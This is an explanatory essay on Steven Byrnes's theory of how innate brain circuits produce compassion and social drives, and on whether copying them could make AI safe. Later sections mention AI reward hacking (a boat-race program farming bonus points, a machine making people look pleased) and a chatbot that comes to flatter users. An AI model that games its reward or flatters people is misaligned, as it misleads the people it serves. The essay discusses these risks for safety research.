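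In reinforcement learning terms, the steering subsystem calculates the reward and the learning subsystem learns how to get more of it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and learns all its strategy from that. The brain's reward function has far more terms. Adam Marblestone, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, points out in the magazine Asterisk that people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure. On this theory, they learn different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

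Byrnes thinks that compassion, spite and the sense of fairness come from innate circuits in the steering subsystem, and that each circuit computes a fairly simple function of its inputs. He wants to find those functions and write them as readable pseudocode. He says neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how rewards change the brain, but almost none on how the brain calculates social rewards. His programme combines theory, a re-examination of published experiments, and new experiments, including mapping the wiring of the hypothalamus.

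The main difficulty is the symbol grounding problem. The cortex learns its concepts during life, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular friend. To the steering subsystem, the cortex's knowledge is like a spreadsheet without labels. Hearing that Xiu finds you cute may produce a very different feeling from hearing that Fang does, but the two thoughts contain the same kinds of data, and an innate circuit somehow has to respond to the right one.

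### From a face to concern for a friend

Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024. His main example is a circuit for compassion, such as a woman might feel when she sees her friend Zoe burn her hand.

The process starts with crude detectors in the woman's brainstem that respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. The evidence for such detectors is good, since nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else. Byrnes conjectures that the detectors all switch on one shared signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). His best guess for its location is the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus.

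Next, a circuit called a short-term predictor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to accompany the flag. A standard learning rule shows how this could work. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the activities of patterns in the cortex, the predictor outputs ŷ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … and adjusts each weight by

Δwᵢ = η · (s − ŷ) · cᵢ

where s is the steering subsystem's actual signal and η is the learning rate. After enough meetings with Zoe, hearing her name is enough to switch on the flag. Animals certainly learn associations like this, for instance between a sound and a shock, and Byrnes is confident about this step. Marblestone calls such predictors Thought Assessors, after another of Byrnes's terms, and says that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them.

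The circuit then has to detect what Zoe feels. Another predictor has learned from the woman's own life to recognise the cortex's pattern for pain, because that pattern is usually active when she is in pain. According to Byrnes, the flag makes her brain ignore her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The patterns for feelings then settle on whatever fits the rest of her thought, which is about Zoe, so the pattern for pain becomes active. The predictor signals displeasure, and because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as Zoe's.

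For this to work, the predictor must stop learning at that moment. If the weight from the pain pattern is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the woman feels no pain herself, the predictor outputs 1, the true signal is 0, and the rule reduces the weight to 0.9. After ten such moments, the weight would be about 0.35, unless pain of her own had restored it. Seeing other people in pain would gradually weaken her response to it. Byrnes therefore proposes that the steering subsystem sets the learning rate to zero whenever the brain isn't attending to its own sensations. He feels "pretty good" about this step, but it is still a conjecture, and he doesn't know which chemical signals would control the attention or the learning rate.

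The steering subsystem now converts Zoe's feeling into a reward for the woman. Byrnes draws this as a circuit diagram, but the simplest formula for it is

reward = a × f × p

where p is how pleased Zoe seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal, which is higher when the encounter seems important. With a set to 1 and some invented values for the rest, the rewards are as follows.

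| | Zoe seems pleased (p = +1) | Zoe seems to be in pain (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe is a friend (f = +0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zoe is an enemy (f = −0.5) | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The top row is compassion and the bottom row is spite. This is the most speculative part of the proposal, and Byrnes says his examples of particular instincts are oversimplified at best. He also leaves open most of what determines f, though he suggests that people who bring good things come to count as friends.

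Finally, the reward trains the learning subsystem. The woman comes to value plans that help Zoe, and the thought of Zoe being well when Zoe isn't there. She has learned to care about Zoe, starting from circuits that contain no information about Zoe. Reward certainly changes what animals pursue, but whether concern for others arises this way depends on all the earlier conjectures.

Byrnes argues that the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. The detectors in the woman's brainstem respond especially strongly when Zoe makes eye contact with her or says hello, and at those moments Zoe is thinking about her. Many of the rewards therefore come when Zoe is pleased with her in particular. Experience partly determines whether the desire to be liked or concern for other people's welfare becomes stronger. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the background, but reacts strongly to eye contact,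 should come to care more about approval. Byrnes predicts that this will tend to happen in people with generally low arousal, but he hasn't checked.

### What the evidence supports

Some of the behaviour that the compassion circuit is meant to explain also occurs in rodents. Byrnes cites one study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and one in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain these results, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

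The evidence for the general division is better. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of neuron types there. Recent atlases, which sort cells by the genes they use, had identified thousands of types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but mostly repeat the same types. The hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain) contain far more types for their size.

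Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law,

number of types = k × (number of neurons)^β

and report that β is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. If β were 0.5, for example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only 10 times as many types. This is what the theory predicts. A general-purpose learner can grow by repeating one design, while a list of innate rules needs special parts for each rule.

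However, Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so this isn't independent support for him. Their preprint is also a review and has not yet been peer-reviewed. The cell counts don't depend on his theory, but other theories could explain them. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's own examples, requires precise control of dozens of muscles in the head, so a region might need many cell types for its reflexes even if its reward signals were simple. The atlases also show great diversity in the interbrain, which includes the thalamus, a structure Byrnes has elsewhere grouped with the learning regions.

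The number of types also makes "fairly simple" harder to interpret. Hundreds of circuits could each be simple, but if they interact, someone who understands one may still be unable to predict what they do together. Chen and Macosko conclude that researchers will have to catalogue every type, because principles learned from one circuit may not apply to the next.

Stimulation experiments are more direct evidence that these regions contain drives. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness. In a few patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused sudden despair, shame or reckless generosity. But a patient who feels shame has already learned what is shameful, so these cases show that the region can trigger the feeling without showing what normally triggers it.

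Marblestone adds evidence that brains calculate elaborate rewards. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out better or worse than expected, and these signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of its memory centre, which suggests it trains many predictors at once. Catherine Dulac's group has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company rewarding.

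A computer model from 2012 shows that crude innate cues can lead to more abstract concepts. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a program a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The program used those events to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn which way people were looking, since people tend to look at what they handle. This makes the learning part of Byrnes's proposal plausible, but the program learned only to recognise things and did not acquire motives or feelings about them.

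### A proposed atlas of five brains

Nobody has yet fully mapped the reward circuitry of mammals. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who runs the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, propose a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative to do so. It would map the whole brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. The project would cost the US government $150 million over five years, about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs.

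The researchers chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in colonies with a single breeding queen. A feature all the brains share might be part of a general design for reward, and one found only in the vole might be involved in pair bonding.

In the first year, the project would publish images of a ten-cubic-millimetre sample. It would complete a map of the male mouse by the end of the second year, then spend the third labelling reward circuits and building an online viewer. In the fourth year, it would map three more species, and AI safety researchers would search the maps for useful circuits. The essay gives no date for the female mouse.

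The budget assumes that a mouse brain will soon cost about $30 million to map, which would require software to do nearly all the proofreading that people do now. Payne's organisation is developing the technology, so he has unusual expertise but also a stake in the answer.

One brain per species is also a small sample, and a vole differs from a mouse in many ways besides its pair bonds. Comparing the vole with a meadow vole, a close relative that doesn't usually form lasting pairs, would be more informative. Some of the differences may not be in the wiring. Researchers have linked the vole's pair bonds partly to where its brain has receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, so labeling those receptors could matter as much as mapping the connections. The plan does include labels for cell types and the main neurotransmitters.

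It is also uncertain how well small mammals can stand in for people. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a 2025 study of the developing hypothalamus found some genetic features that mammals share and others that changed only in humans. Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

The atlas is one of several related ideas in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Payne, published in 2024. The roadmap evaluates seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer. The closest to Byrnes's programme is to infer the brain's reward functions. Researchers could do this partly by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an animal's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. But different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A rat might free a trapped companion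 because it wants the companion to be well or because it wants the distress calls to stop. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the rat can silence the calls without opening the trap. Brain recordings and wiring maps would narrow the possibilities further.

The roadmap's other proposals include simulating an animal's brain together with its body, and training AI systems on brain recordings so that they represent the world more like people do. Mineault and colleagues want to copy only selected features, because people also wage war and favour those close to them. They admit that neuroscience has been too slow. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record electrically doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

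### Whether the circuit would work in a machine

Even a perfect description of the compassion circuit might be useless to today's AI companies. The circuit learns to recognize pain in others from the learner's own pain, and a language model has no body to provide that signal. Engineers could invent a substitute, but they would be designing the most important part with no biological example to copy.

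Byrnes replies that he is preparing for a different kind of AI. He expects language models to fall short of general intelligence, and researchers to end up with a more brain-like system that learns continuously, plans with a model of the world and learns from reward. Somebody would have to write that system's reward function. Marblestone concedes that Byrnes's theory would be of little use for AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough. Language models have continued to improve, which makes Byrnes's prediction look less likely to be right, though it doesn't show that they can do everything he has in mind.

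Byrnes's theory implies that upbringing is a further problem. In his theory, the same innate circuit can produce either compassion or a craving for approval, depending on when it fires. If this is right, engineers need to copy suitable experiences as well as the circuit. A child spends years among people who are roughly its equals, whereas an AI system may meet millions of people briefly, most of whom want something from it. Byrnes says researchers need a much better plan for training data and environments.

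A capable learner may also find ways to get the reward without doing what the reward was for. Chen and Macosko compare people who eat refined sugar with a program that was supposed to win a boat race but circled endlessly to collect bonus points. A machine rewarded for signs of pleasure could learn to make people look pleased even when they aren't. Animals evolved many drives that check one another, which limits this problem, so Chen and Macosko think AI needs a much richer reward function. If they are right, an engineer who copies only compassion may leave out the other drives that keep it in check.

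Copying these circuits could also copy cruelty. In the formula above, compassion and spite come from the same circuit, and only the sign of f differs. Byrnes also sketches a similar circuit that would make people enjoy being feared. He replies, as do Mineault and colleagues, that engineers can choose what to copy. They could leave out the wish to be feared and keep f from falling below zero. This is an advantage over uploading a person, which would copy every motive. But nobody knows what else depends on the parts they would leave out. People may need some hostility to resist exploitation, and a machine that treated everyone as a friend might help someone who meant harm.

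The wish to be liked is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on a separate part of the circuit. It appears whenever the circuit fires mainly while other people are paying attention to the learner. A chatbot is in that situation most of the time it is running, so one with a faithful copy of this circuit might come to flatter its users.

Another doubt, raised by one of Byrnes's readers, is that human instincts may not lead a powerful being to care about one that is much weaker and very unlike it, since nobody is kind to microorganisms. The reply was that dogs can be kind to people and to goats, which must look, sound and smell quite unlike a dog. This shows that kindness can cross species, but dogs depend on people, and a superhuman machine might not depend on anyone.

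### The risk of learning the wrong half first

Research on the brain could also make AI more dangerous before it makes AI safer. Byrnes believes that anyone who understood the cortex's learning algorithm could soon build extremely capable AI, so he wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem first. He thinks the opposite is happening, because the neuroscientists who know the most about algorithms mostly study the cortex, which he also considers easier to understand.

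He still supports mapping the brain's wiring. The maps reveal little about how the cortex learns, but the wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem should contain much of the innate logic, so the maps should help safety more than capability.

That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully cover the atlas. Marblestone and Payne would publish the map of the whole mouse brain a year before they finished labelling its reward circuits, and they list brain-inspired AI engineering and more efficient computer chips among the benefits. A critic of brain emulation has argued more generally that partial knowledge of the brain arrives long before complete knowledge, and that AI companies can use it. The steering subsystem itself also rewards play and exploration, and an engineer could copy those rewards just to make a system learn faster, without any safety purpose.

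The planners could reduce the risk by labelling and releasing the hypothalamus and brainstem data first. Some risk would remain, because copying the compassion circuit also requires understanding the predictors that connect innate signals to learned concepts, and those are in the learning subsystem.

### What would show that a motive can be copied

Researchers would first have to find the circuit in an animal. Byrnes suggests locating a brainstem face detector and testing the groups of cells it connects to, any of which might carry the flag. If researchers silenced the right group in a rat, the rat should stop helping its companions but still recognise them, seek food and avoid pain. Reversing the friend-or-enemy signal should make the rat work to harm a companion it had helped. A loss of interest in everything would be much weaker evidence that researchers had found the circuit.

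They would then have to build the circuit into an artificial learner that gets no direct reward for helping. The learner would live in a simulated world with others, and its innate detectors would respond only to simple cues, such as a cry. After training, researchers would test whether the learner helps when there are no such cues, such as when it can only infer from a written message that a stranger is about to be hurt. It should help even if it loses something by helping and nobody will find out. They should also let it choose between making someone better off and merely making them look pleased.

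For comparison, researchers would need a system trained on people's ratings, with equal tuning and computation, and versions of the circuit with one part scrambled. In one of these versions, the predictor that detects other people's feelings would never stop learning. Byrnes's theory predicts that this learner would care at first, then gradually stop as it saw more suffering that it didn't feel. If that happened, and the intact circuit produced lasting concern in several kinds of learner with different simulated bodies, researchers would have good reason to think the circuit works outside a brain. They would still have to repeat the test with more capable learners, because those are the most likely to find a way around the reward.
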